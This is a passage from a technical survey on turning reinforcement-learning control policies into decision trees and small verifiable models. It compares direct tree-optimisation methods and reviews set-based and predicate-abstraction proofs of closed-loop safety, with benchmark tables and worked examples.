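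For inputs between 0.2 and 0.8, simple bounds show that the first unit of the two-unit controller at the start of this section is always active and the second always inactive, so u = x and the verifier does not need to split the problem into cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains that bounds can also reveal early that some combinations of active and inactive units are impossible, which removes whole branches at once. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as the state of the art and lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the tools that use it. Such a tool may prove a property of a network whose full tree would be too large to build.

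Full conversion is therefore most attractive for a network with few inputs that a solver has to analyse many times over a wide range of states. Closed-loop verification of a small controller is one such case, since the same network appears at every time step. But the number of possible sequences of leaves still grows with the length of the run, and conversion does not simplify the equations of motion. This probably explains why the tree did not get past ten steps of CartPole in the single-formula test.

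*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) includes a proof that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, although it reduces to a linear program without the ReLUs. Once a network has been converted into a tree, a property of the controller alone is easy to check, because each leaf needs only a linear program or a few of them. If conversion always took polynomial time, it would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. In the hardest cases, conversion moves the difficulty from the proof to the construction of the tree.

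### What exactness transfers

An exact tree gives the same outputs as its network, so it has the same safety, stability and robustness, and the same faults. Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree and deploying the network. If the tree were only approximate, this would also require a proven limit on how far the two controllers differ.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and that the tree and the network break ties the same way. On a computer, their rounding errors can differ because the tree multiplies the weights together in advance while the network applies them layer by layer. The two could therefore choose different actions in states extremely close to a boundary, so a careful proof would leave a small margin there.

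Exactness does not make a tree readable, which depends mostly on its size. Aytekin's simplest example shows how informative a small tree can be. He trained a network with four hidden units to approximate y = x² for inputs from −2.5 to 2.5, using leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The full tree had 16 leaves, and removing the redundant tests left five:

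| Inputs | Network output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The boundaries are not symmetric around zero, so the network has not learned that x² is symmetric. Comparing each formula with x² over its whole interval proves that the error in the training range is never more than about 0.4, which testing on samples could not prove. The error is largest at x = 2.5. Outside the training range, the last formula continues as a straight line, and at x = 5 it gives 14.5 instead of 25.

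A tree can also take less computation to run. Aytekin's second network separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. Its tree stores 39 parameters, compared with the network's 15. However, each input follows only one path through the tree, so the tree needs an average of about 8 additions and multiplications per input instead of 25. This advantage applies to small networks. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the tree took longer to choose an action as the number of layers increased.

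### Small networks trained for conversion

A large network rarely has a readable exact tree, so Orfanos and Lelis train a small policy network. They use actor-critic reinforcement learning, which trains the policy network to choose actions and a second network to estimate their value. Only the policy network needs to be converted into a tree, so the value network can be large. The policy network doesn't learn by imitating a separate teacher.

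A policy with one hidden neuron was enough to solve a continuous version of MountainCar. Its exact tree has one test and two leaves, but the formulas contain several terms that hardly matter. Orfanos and Lelis dropped these terms, leaving a simple rule that accelerates left if the car is moving left, and right otherwise. The exact tree scored 92.8 on average and the simplified rule 92.2. A score of 90 counts as solving the task. The rule is much easier to understand, but it is not equivalent to the network, so a proof about the rule would not automatically apply to the network.

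They also compared six-neuron policies with trees and programs of the same depth produced by three methods that imitate a teacher. One method is a modified VIPER with a linear formula in each leaf. The table gives average returns (higher is better).

| Task | VIPER | VIPER with linear leaves | NDPS | 6 neurons | 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.2 | −4.2 | −5.8 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
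| Walker2d | 771 | 4,600 | 3,672 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 2,052 | 1,646 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,763 | 3,485 | 3,569 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,505 | 4,875 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 362 | 335 | 366 | 271 |
| Bipedal walker | 193 | 301 | 273 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −225 | −147 | −137 | −142 |

The six-neuron policies had a higher average than all three imitation methods on five of the eight tasks, with large leads on Hopper and the half-cheetah. On Walker2d, their lead over VIPER with linear leaves was only 197 points, with standard deviations of 446 and 318, although Orfanos and Lelis call the margin large. Qiu and Zhu's method, which also works without a teacher, beat the six-neuron policies at the same depth on Walker2d (5,178), the half-cheetah (10,773) and Ant (5,680), and lost to them on the other five tasks. Each average comes from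 three to five training runs. The results suggest that imitation is sometimes unnecessary if the final program may have oblique tests and linear leaves. Orfanos and Lelis say they did not evaluate whether the programs are easy to understand, and a 32-neuron policy that passes through thousands of patterns is unlikely to be.

Another way to limit the tree's size is to choose it before training. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) encodes an oblique tree as an equivalent ReLU network, trains the network by gradient descent, and converts it back. A tree with k tests on n inputs becomes a network with k(n + 1) trainable weights, the same number as in the tree. For example, a tree with seven tests on four inputs has 35 weights. The final tree keeps the chosen size, so the conversion doesn't create a large number of regions that need pruning.

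Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) encode a network as an equivalent set of linear control policies, chosen to be easy to verify, and then optimise those policies. The optimisation changes the policies, so a proof about the final set does not apply to the original network.

*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) replaces weighted sums with symbols to make its decision trees easier to read. Its example tree sorts landscapes into seven types, such as swamp, steppe and mangrove. Each variable in its trees takes one of a finite set of values, so the method suits classification by named features better than controllers that take continuous positions and speeds as inputs.

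## Compact policies trained without distillation (2022 onwards)

VIPER and NDPS first train a network and then search for a small policy that imitates it. Orfanos and Lelis's six-neuron policies suggested that this two-step process is sometimes unnecessary. Other methods search directly for the small policy with the highest return. They can outperform imitation because the best small policy may follow a different strategy from the best large one.

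### Two strategies for one small tree

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid of 3 × 3 cells from the bottom-left corner to an exit at the top right, with a hole in the bottom-right corner. The quickest route is a zigzag (right, up, right, up) that takes four steps. Another route goes up the left side and along the top, and takes six steps because part of it is muddy. The teacher takes the zigzag. The tree may contain only one test, on the robot's row or column:

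| Tree | Agreement with the teacher's four decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the left column, up elsewhere | 3 of 4 | Gets stuck against the top wall |
| Up in the right column, right elsewhere | 3 of 4 | Falls into the hole |
| Right in the top row, up elsewhere | 2 of 4 | Reaches the exit in six steps |

The two trees that imitate the teacher most closely never reach the exit. The third tree disagrees with the teacher at the first step of every run, so collecting more data with DAgger would not make it the closest imitation.

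A more complicated policy may also perform only slightly better than a simple one. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze in which a robot slips into an unintended cell 10% of the time. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 avoids a staircase-shaped part of the maze and takes 13.3 steps, only 4% more. Some systems also have several optimal policies, and a teacher represents just one of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit into a tree of depth 2 where the one from a standard solver did not fit into a tree of depth 5.

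### Optimal trees for known systems

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) compute the best tree of a given size without a teacher. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is a finite list of states and actions with the probability and reward of every transition. It starts from a standard linear program:

maximise Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a)

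subject to Σ x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a)·x(s′,a) for every state s

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and γ is the discount factor. The variable x(s,a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ. The constraint requires the policy to leave each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. The left-hand sum runs over actions, and the right-hand sum runs over all previous states s′ and their actions.

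On its own, this program gives an optimal policy but doesn't limit its complexity. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables for the test at each node, the side of the test on which each state falls, and the action at each leaf. If the tree does not choose action a in state s, x(s,a) must be zero. Otherwise x(s,a) can be at most 1/(1 − γ), which is the count for a policy that never leaves s (100 when γ is 0.99). The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, for which good commercial solvers exist. As the solver runs, it improves both its best tree and an upper bound on the return of every tree of that size. When the best tree's return equals the bound, the tree is provably optimal for its size, which VIPER cannot guarantee.

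Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 MDPs, with trees of depth 3 (at most seven tests and eight leaves). A random policy scores 0 and an unrestricted optimal policy scores 1.

| System | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours | Time to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 s |
| Frozen Lake 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98 s |
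| Frozen Lake 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Not proved |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2,533 s |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 315 s |
| System administrator, tree | 128 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | Not proved |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 s |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | Not proved |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.58 | Not proved |
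| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1,219 s |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 s |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 | Not proved |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 | Not proved |

After two hours, OMDT was ahead of VIPER on eight systems, level on three and behind on two. A poor teacher cannot explain VIPER's losses, because its teacher was optimal and had exact Q-values. After five minutes, VIPER was still ahead on seven systems. VIPER also won clearly on tic-tac-toe, the largest system, where OMDT's optimization problem has over 218,000 constraints.

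In the 12 × 12 version of Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, VIPER wasted leaves on copying the teacher's actions in the right-hand part of the grid. The teacher often passes through that part, but the small tree never reached it in its own runs and still walked into holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves only for parts of the grid that its own runs reached.

The gap on XOR has a different explanation. A tree of depth 3 can represent the optimal policy, but the greedy CART algorithm failed to find it because no single split separates the actions in an XOR pattern. A better tree learner might have closed the gap while still imitating the teacher.

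### Larger systems

OMDT scales poorly because its flow constraints link every state to every other. SPOT, which Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, introduced, separates the dynamics from the tree. It computes the value V of each state under the current tree and holds these values fixed. Each action then has a fixed score,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

and the solver looks for the tree whose actions have the highest total score. SPOT evaluates the new tree and repeats. VIPER's Q-values come from the teacher, whereas SPOT's come from its own previous tree.

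With the scores fixed, each state contributes separately to the total, so the solver can process states in parallel and needs to branch only on the choices that define the tree. For one iteration on firewire, a system with 4,093 states, the general-purpose solver Gurobi took 11,528 seconds and SPOT's solver took 15.9 seconds on ten cores.

The complete method gained less. With an hour per system and trees of depth 3, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine systems and lost on four. At depth 4, it won on seven. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it scored 0.638 on firewire at depth 3, compared with OMDT's 0.049, but its score on tiger and antelope fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Some of the reported percentages are misleading, such as a 506% gain for a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

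SPOT's guarantee is also weaker than OMDT's. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimum if the trees can represent an optimal policy. The proof doesn't cover trees that are too small to do so, which is the case where direct optimisation matters most.

Andriushchenko and colleagues search whole families of trees at a time with their tool dtPAYNT:

1. Take a family of trees, and let each state choose any action that at least one tree in the family would give it. Compute the best policy under this rule. The states need not agree on one tree, so no tree in the family can do better.
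2. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole family.
3. Otherwise, ask an SMT solver whether some tree in the family represents the policy. If so, store that tree as the new best.
4. If not, the solver returns a small set of states whose actions conflict. Use them to split the family in two, and repeat for each half.

In the slippery maze, the first policy takes 12.8 steps. No tree of depth 2 can represent it, so the search splits the family of policies until only the 13.3-step policy is left.

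The loop would eventually find the best tree of a given depth, but on most benchmarks it reached the 20-minute limit first. In tests on 21 systems with trees of depth up to 8, dtPAYNT and OMDT did about equally well on the smaller systems, and OMDT was never better on the larger ones. dtPAYNT can also shrink an existing tree by replacing one subtree at a time. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut an optimal tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour, and the smaller tree scored 0.99. dtPAYNT works only where a good small tree exists. On one maze that needed a deeper tree, it scored 0.76.

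### Training trees by gradient

All three methods need a finite MDP with known probabilities, while VIPER needs only a simulator and handles continuous states. A direct method that works under the same conditions as VIPER has to improve a tree by trial and error, as reinforcement learning does for networks. This is difficult because a hard test such as "is x above 0?" is a step function. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show how to move the threshold. Verma and colleagues' PROPEL algorithm avoided this problem by using a network for its gradient steps.

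Qiu and Zhu's method, described earlier, trains a soft mixture of programs instead. It blends the two branches of each test using weights from the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It then keeps one program structure, restores the sharp thresholds, and retrains the constants.

Hardening can change the behaviour a great deal because it removes the gentle pushes near a test's boundary, which the controller may depend on. For example, a soft test on x might weight a push of +1 by σ(x) and a push of −1 by 1 − σ(x). At x = 0.5, σ(x) is 0.62, so the average push is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The hard version pushes with the full +1.

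*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) measured the loss, averaged over three training runs. In the table, "soft", "hardened" and "retrained" are the three stages of Qiu and Zhu's method. Higher scores are better.

| Task | PPO teacher | VIPER | Soft | Hardened | Retrained | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | −780.4 | −1,107.5 | 250.4 | −848.8 | −443.8 | 723.9 |
| Ant in a maze | −657.0 | −996.5 | 363.4 | −506.3 | −223.6 | 220.3 |
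| Pusher | −87.1 | −87.9 | −82.4 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Mountain car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |

Retraining recovered the performance lost in hardening on the pusher and DoorKey tasks but not on the half-cheetah or the ant. Adjusting the remaining constants may not make up for a useful branch that hardening removed.

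DiPRL penalizes the entropy of the mixture of structures, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, so that the mixture concentrates on one program during training. If the entropy is at most ε when training ends, discarding the other structures changes the return by at most Δε/(1 − γ), where Δ bounds the difference in value between the kept and discarded branches. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound equals Δ, so the entropy must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. The bound also doesn't account for replacing smooth tests with sharp ones. On the ant task, DiPRL still scored well below the soft program.

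VIPER's tree and the programs had the same maximum depth of 6. VIPER did better than DiPRL on mountain car and acrobot (−67.8 against −79.9), where it had a strong teacher and nearly matched it. It did worse on DoorKey and lunar lander (164.3 against 260.2), where the tree could not match a strong teacher, and on the first three tasks in the table, where the teacher did poorly. Despite the equal depth limit, the tree could be much larger, since a tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves, while these programs are a single chain of if-then-else rules with far fewer actions. But each rule in a program tests a weighted sum of all the variables, and on cart-pole one such rule earned the full 500 points.

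SYMPOL, introduced by Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, always collects rewards with a hard, axis-aligned tree, because it rounds the sigmoid to 0 or 1. It ignores the rounding only when computing the gradient, where it uses the sigmoid's slope, a technique called a *straight-through operator*. If x is 0.5 above the threshold, the tree takes the "yes" branch with certainty, but the gradient uses a slope of 0.24 instead of zero.

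The policy needs no conversion after training, so it loses no performance at that step. However, the gradient is inexact and training is unstable, since changing a test at the root can send most states down different paths. Marton and colleagues counter this instability by collecting more steps between updates as training goes on. They report trees of about 50 nodes on average, compared with about 1,000 for VIPER. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable methods and earned significantly higher rewards than other tree learners on several tasks.

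DTPO, the 2024 method of Vos and Verwer, takes gradient information from reinforcement learning and updates the tree with the heuristics used for regression trees, which predict numbers instead of classes. This avoids differentiating the tree. Its small trees performed competitively with trees extracted from networks. Like other policy-gradient methods, it can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. DTPO has no equivalent of OMDT's upper bound, which would reveal such a failure.

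### Networks built to be verified

A policy can also stay partly neural if a verifier can handle its structure. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues divide the state space into a grid before training. The network receives only the boundaries of the current cell and outputs the coefficients of a linear formula that the policy applies to the exact state. All states in a cell therefore share one formula, so evaluating the network once per cell recovers the whole policy exactly.

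Their example has two state variables between −2 and 2, divided into four cells. The trained formulas for two of them are

a = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂ when both variables are negative

a = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂ when both are zero or positive

As the state approaches the origin, the first formula tends to −0.166, while the second gives −0.295, so the action jumps at the boundary. A verifier can handle this jump because it treats the cells as separate cases.

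Tian and colleagues report verification up to 438 times faster than for conventional networks, with comparable rewards. On a system with 12 state variables, their analysis covered up to seven times as many steps as existing tools did. Unlike exact conversion of an ordinary ReLU network, their method fixes the number of pieces in advance. But the grid has to be coarse when there are many variables, because splitting each of 12 variables in two gives 4,096 cells, and splitting each into ten gives a trillion.

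*MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) still distils a teacher, but into several small networks instead of a tree. The teacher has an extra narrow layer just before its output. For each important neuron in that layer, a separate network with 4 to 16 hidden neurons learns to predict the neuron's value, and the teacher's final linear formulas combine the predictions into an action. The baseline is one network of the same small size, trained with DAgger to imitate the teacher.

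| Task | Small networks × neurons | Teacher | One small network | MAGNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 × 4 | 500 | 97 | 500 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 × 8 | 4,807 | −92 | 4,570 |
| Ant | 6 × 8 | 4,533 | 882 | 4,287 |
| Continuous mountain car | 1 × 16 | 93.3 | 0 | 89.2 |
| Acrobot | 1 × 16 | −61.6 | −70 | −76.8 |

In the first three rows, MAGNets has two to six times as many neurons as the baseline, so its lead does not show that splitting the policy helps. Only the last two rows compare policies of equal size, and each method does better in one of them.

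To verify a policy, Dey and colleagues divide the state space into boxes, compute the range of each small network's output over each box, and combine the ranges. On mountain car, they used 252 boxes, and more than one action was possible in only a few of them. Combining ranges can overestimate the possible outputs because it ignores the fact that all the networks receive the same state. If one network outputs x and another −x for x between 0 and 1, their sum is always 0, but adding their ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. Smaller boxes reduce this error but increase the number of cases to check.

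## Proving closed-loop safety of tree policies (2023 onwards)

Closed-loop safety is hard to prove for decision trees, even though a solver can check a single step by going through the leaves one at a time. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) studied the *reach-avoid* problem of deciding whether a system always reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. They proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every tree policy, even when the dynamics are as simple as possible. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem solvable in principle, but the computation can still be enormous.

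### A tree can run a program

In the simplest systems that Schilling and colleagues considered, each step just adds the action to the state, so each leaf of the tree holds the amount to add to each variable. All tests in the tree are axis-aligned.

Such a system can imitate a *two-counter machine*, a minimal computer whose memory consists of two whole numbers, a and b. Its instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every one of their programs whether it eventually stops. Here is a short program:

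1. Add one to a.
2. If b is zero, go to line 1.
3. Stop.

The system that imitates it has three state variables: a, b and the line number n. The tree has three tests and four leaves:

| Leaf | Added to a | Added to b | Added to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ≤ 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 < n ≤ 2 and b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 < n ≤ 2 and b > 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| n > 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

From (a, b, n) = (0, 0, 1), the system moves to (1, 0, 2), then (1, 0, 1), then (2, 0, 2), and so on. This program never stops, because b is always zero. Only the last leaf can bring n to 0, so if the goal is n = 0, the system reaches it exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that answered the reach-avoid question for every tree could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. The same argument works for safety alone if n = 0 is unsafe.

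With a limit on the number of steps, the reach-avoid problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and at least as hard as every problem in NP. The reach-avoid problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can guess a starting state and simulate the run, storing only the current state and the step count, which needs just 20 binary digits for up to a million steps.

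To show that the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, Schilling and colleagues built a tree that imitates a computer with a fixed amount of memory. The system has one state variable for each memory cell, one for the computer's internal state and one for its position in memory. The tree looks up the internal state, the position and the symbol at that position, and the leaf it reaches makes the required change. Their example, which reads a one-letter input, needs five variables and 36 leaves.

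These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out a proof for a particular controller. For example, the 2018 proof for toy Pong covers unlimited play. The undecidability proof also relies on counters that can grow forever, and few physical quantities can grow that way.

Safety remains hard to prove after a tree replaces the network, because the controller and the system affect each other over many steps. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is undecidable even without a controller. Practical verifiers, like the one in REVEL, therefore enclose the reachable states in a larger set and check that set for unsafe states.

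### Following a set of states through a tree

A controller usually acts at regular intervals and holds its action in between. Most earlier checks looked only at the moments when the controller acts, so they could miss a drone that leaves its flight corridor briefly and returns before the next check. Schilling and colleagues gave the first algorithm that also covers the time in between. For each control period, it works as follows:

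1. Send the current set of states down the tree. If the whole set lies on one side of a test, follow only that branch. Otherwise, split the set and follow both.
2. For each piece, enclose all the states that the system could pass through during the period under that leaf's action. If the enclosure touches an unsafe state, the proof fails.
3. Enclose the states that the system could be in at the end of the period, and start again from there.

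A thermostat shows the splitting. At each step, a room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the outside temperature of 10 °C. The tree has two leaves: the heater is on if T is at most 20, which adds 2 degrees, and otherwise it is off. The next temperature is

T − 0.1(T − 10) + h

where h is 2 or 0. If the room starts between 19 and 21 degrees, the first two steps are:

| Step | Temperatures before | Heater | Temperatures after |
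|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 20 | On | 20.1 to 21 |
| 1 | 20 to 21 | Off | 19 to 19.9 |
| 2 | 20.1 to 21 | Off | 19.09 to 19.9 |
| 2 | 19 to 19.9 | On | 20.1 to 20.91 |

Step 1 splits the set at 20 degrees, but step 2 needs no split because neither piece crosses the threshold. A safety proof doesn't need step 2, because after step 1 every possible temperature is already within the starting range of 19 to 21 degrees, so the room can never leave it. Schilling and colleagues use the same *fixpoint check* to extend a proof to unlimited time.

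Now suppose the room must never exceed 21.1 degrees. A crude verifier might treat the two occurrences of T in the formula as independent. For step 1, it then gets 20 to 21.1 with the heater on and 18.9 to 20 with the heater off, slightly wider than the true ranges. In step 2, the heater is on for the range from 18.9 to 20, and the verifier computes a maximum of 20 − 0.89 + 2 = 21.11. This is a false alarm, since the room never gets above 21. The verifier combined the 20 from the top of the range with the 0.89 from the bottom, and no single temperature gives both.

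Schilling and colleagues avoid most of this error by using *Taylor models*, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an error interval and so record how quantities depend on each other. A Taylor model is hard to split, so their program first encloses it in a box and then splits the box. Enclosing it causes most of the remaining error, which builds up over time. König and colleagues work in discrete time and use boxes by default, so they can split sets at axis-aligned tests without error.

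The verifier also has to keep the number of sets manageable. Schilling and colleagues do not split a set if all the leaves it reaches have the same action, and they drop any set that earlier ones already cover. Other verifiers merge sets, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes merging boxes that fall in the same region of the controller. Merging reduces the number of cases, but the merged box usually includes states outside the original boxes, which can cause more false alarms.

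### What the set-based proofs cover

Schilling and colleagues tested the algorithm on trees that imitate neural networks. They built these trees with VIPER, except for the quadcopter's, which they fitted to 500 recorded decisions of a network.

| System | Tree nodes | Actions | Time | Proved property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 177 | 8 | 84 s | Stays in a corridor and reaches its end |
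| Cart-pole | 5 | 2 | 15 s | Pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 2 | 101 s | Free end swings up to a target height |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 2 | 113 s | Free end swings up to a target height |
| Mountain car | 9 | 3 | 7 s | Reaches the top within 132 steps |

The paper's text gives longer times for three of these systems, including 6.5 minutes for the quadcopter, and does not explain the difference.

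The cart-pole result is a clear advance on the 2018 check, which covered ten steps of a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues had suggested that finding an invariant set might make such approximations unnecessary. The new proof uses the nonlinear equations, and the fixpoint check extends it to unlimited time. But the fixpoint covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The tree does not use the cart's position, and the proof does not rule out the cart running off the end of its track.

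The proof for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, is more limited. It covers starting angles in ranges only 0.001 radians wide, plus one separate starting state. Schilling and colleagues also could not verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down, in a preliminary attempt. They found that tree size matters less than how often the set of reachable states falls on both sides of a test.

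Part of the gain comes from using the tree's structure. The specialised algorithm follows only the branches that the current set of states can reach, and it evaluates the tree's tests only when the controller acts. JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, analysed the first four of 25 control periods for the cart-pole in 22 seconds, then got stuck at the first split.

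The quadcopter allows a rough comparison with neural verification. In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues verified the network that the tree imitates. They had to divide the starting set into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each, or at least 160 minutes in total. Verifying the tree took 6.5 minutes without any division. This is at least about 25 times faster, but the two results come from different tools, and neural verifiers have improved since 2019.

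### Grouping states with predicates

A single tree may be too crude to imitate a network well. A *tree ensemble* uses many trees, adds up their scores for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. An ensemble is harder to verify than a single tree. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16²⁰ (about 10²⁴) combinations of leaves, although many are impossible.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) verifies ensembles by grouping states. A *predicate* is a condition such as "x ≥ 7", and states that satisfy the same predicates are grouped together. The verifier draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can move the system from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

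Suppose a robot starts at position 7, 8 or 9 in a corridor, with a pit at position 0. The policy moves left from 1 and 2, right from 3, 4 and 5, and left from 6 and above. The predicates "x = 0" and "x ≥ 7" give three groups: the pit, the middle (1 to 6) and the start (7 to 9). An arrow goes from the start to the middle because the robot can move from 7 to 6, and another goes from the middle to the pit because the policy would move left from 1. The resulting path from the start to the pit is a false alarm, because the robot never reaches 1 or 2.

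The verifier finds that no real run follows this path and adds the predicate "x ≥ 5" to rule it out. This predicate splits the middle into positions 1 to 4 and positions 5 and 6. From 5 the robot moves to 6, and from 6 back to 5, so no arrow leads towards the pit and the proof succeeds.

Each possible arrow requires a query, such as "is there a state in the middle group where the policy chooses left and ends up in the pit?" Jain and colleagues answer these queries with Veritas, a tool for tree ensembles. Veritas can determine whether any input in a given box makes the ensemble choose a given action, but it cannot directly handle a condition that links two variables, such as x′ = x − 1, where x′ is the position after a move to the left.

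They get around this limit by adding trees to the ensemble. Each new tree heavily penalizes the action if the input violates the condition. If total scores always lie between −2 and 5, a penalty of −7 leaves the action with at most −2, so it cannot beat any other action. With positions from 0 to 9, nine of the 100 pairs of x and x′ satisfy x′ = x − 1, so the encoding needs one small tree for each of the other 91. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but the conditions in these queries are usually short.

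The benchmarks were mostly planning tasks with integer variables, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and storing aircraft parts. Jain and colleagues trained the ensembles to imitate neural networks and compared several ways of verifying them:

- Veritas was at least ten times faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, except that Gurobi was competitive on the smallest block-stacking tasks.
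- The ensembles were faster to verify than their neural teachers in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds to prove safe, while verification of the teacher had not finished after 12 hours. The neural queries used Marabou, a solver designed for networks.
- The general model checker nuXmv did better on some tasks and worse on others. Its own version of predicate abstraction, which does not restrict the groups' arrows to the policy's choices, ran out of memory on every task.

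In almost all cases, the ensembles agreed with their teachers on nearly every state and reached the goal about as often. The exception was the aircraft logistics task, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to learn. In a robot navigation task, one teacher network could drive into a wall, while the ensembles that imitated it turned away at the last step and were safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. Safety proved for these ensembles would not have held for the network.

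*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) tracks the exact set of reached states instead of grouping states as predicate abstraction does. It stores this set as a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the state. At each step, the method finds the reached states in which the policy chooses each action and adds their successors. It stops when it finds an unsafe state or when no new states appear. On the standard benchmarks, it took less time than predicate abstraction and verified more policies. It works only if every variable has a finite range of integer values.

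### Networks made of logical formulas

A network can also be easier to verify if its neurons compute logical formulas. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests *formula neural networks*, whose inputs are yes-or-no conditions such as "y ≤ 5". Each hidden neuron combines some of these conditions with either "and" or "or". The output layer scores each action by adding up the weights of the formulas that are true.

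Putrich and colleagues trained these networks to imitate ordinary teacher networks on 26 planning tasks. One version learned only which action the teacher chose (classification), and another learned the teacher's score for every action (regression). They used predicate abstraction with a limit of 24 hours per policy.

| Policy | Verifications finished, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 5 |
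| Formula network, classification | 12 |
| Formula network, regression | 16 |

The largest speedups were from 22,528 seconds to 43 and from 1,523 seconds to 35. Using conditions from the task description as inputs, instead of one input for each value of each variable, made the formulas about five times smaller and reduced the number of timeouts.

However, most of the completed checks found the policy unsafe. Only four regression networks were safe, the same number as among the teachers. The faster checks therefore exposed more faults but did not increase the number of safe controllers. Many of the teachers were faulty too, as Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by sampling for 18 of the 21 teachers whose verification timed out.

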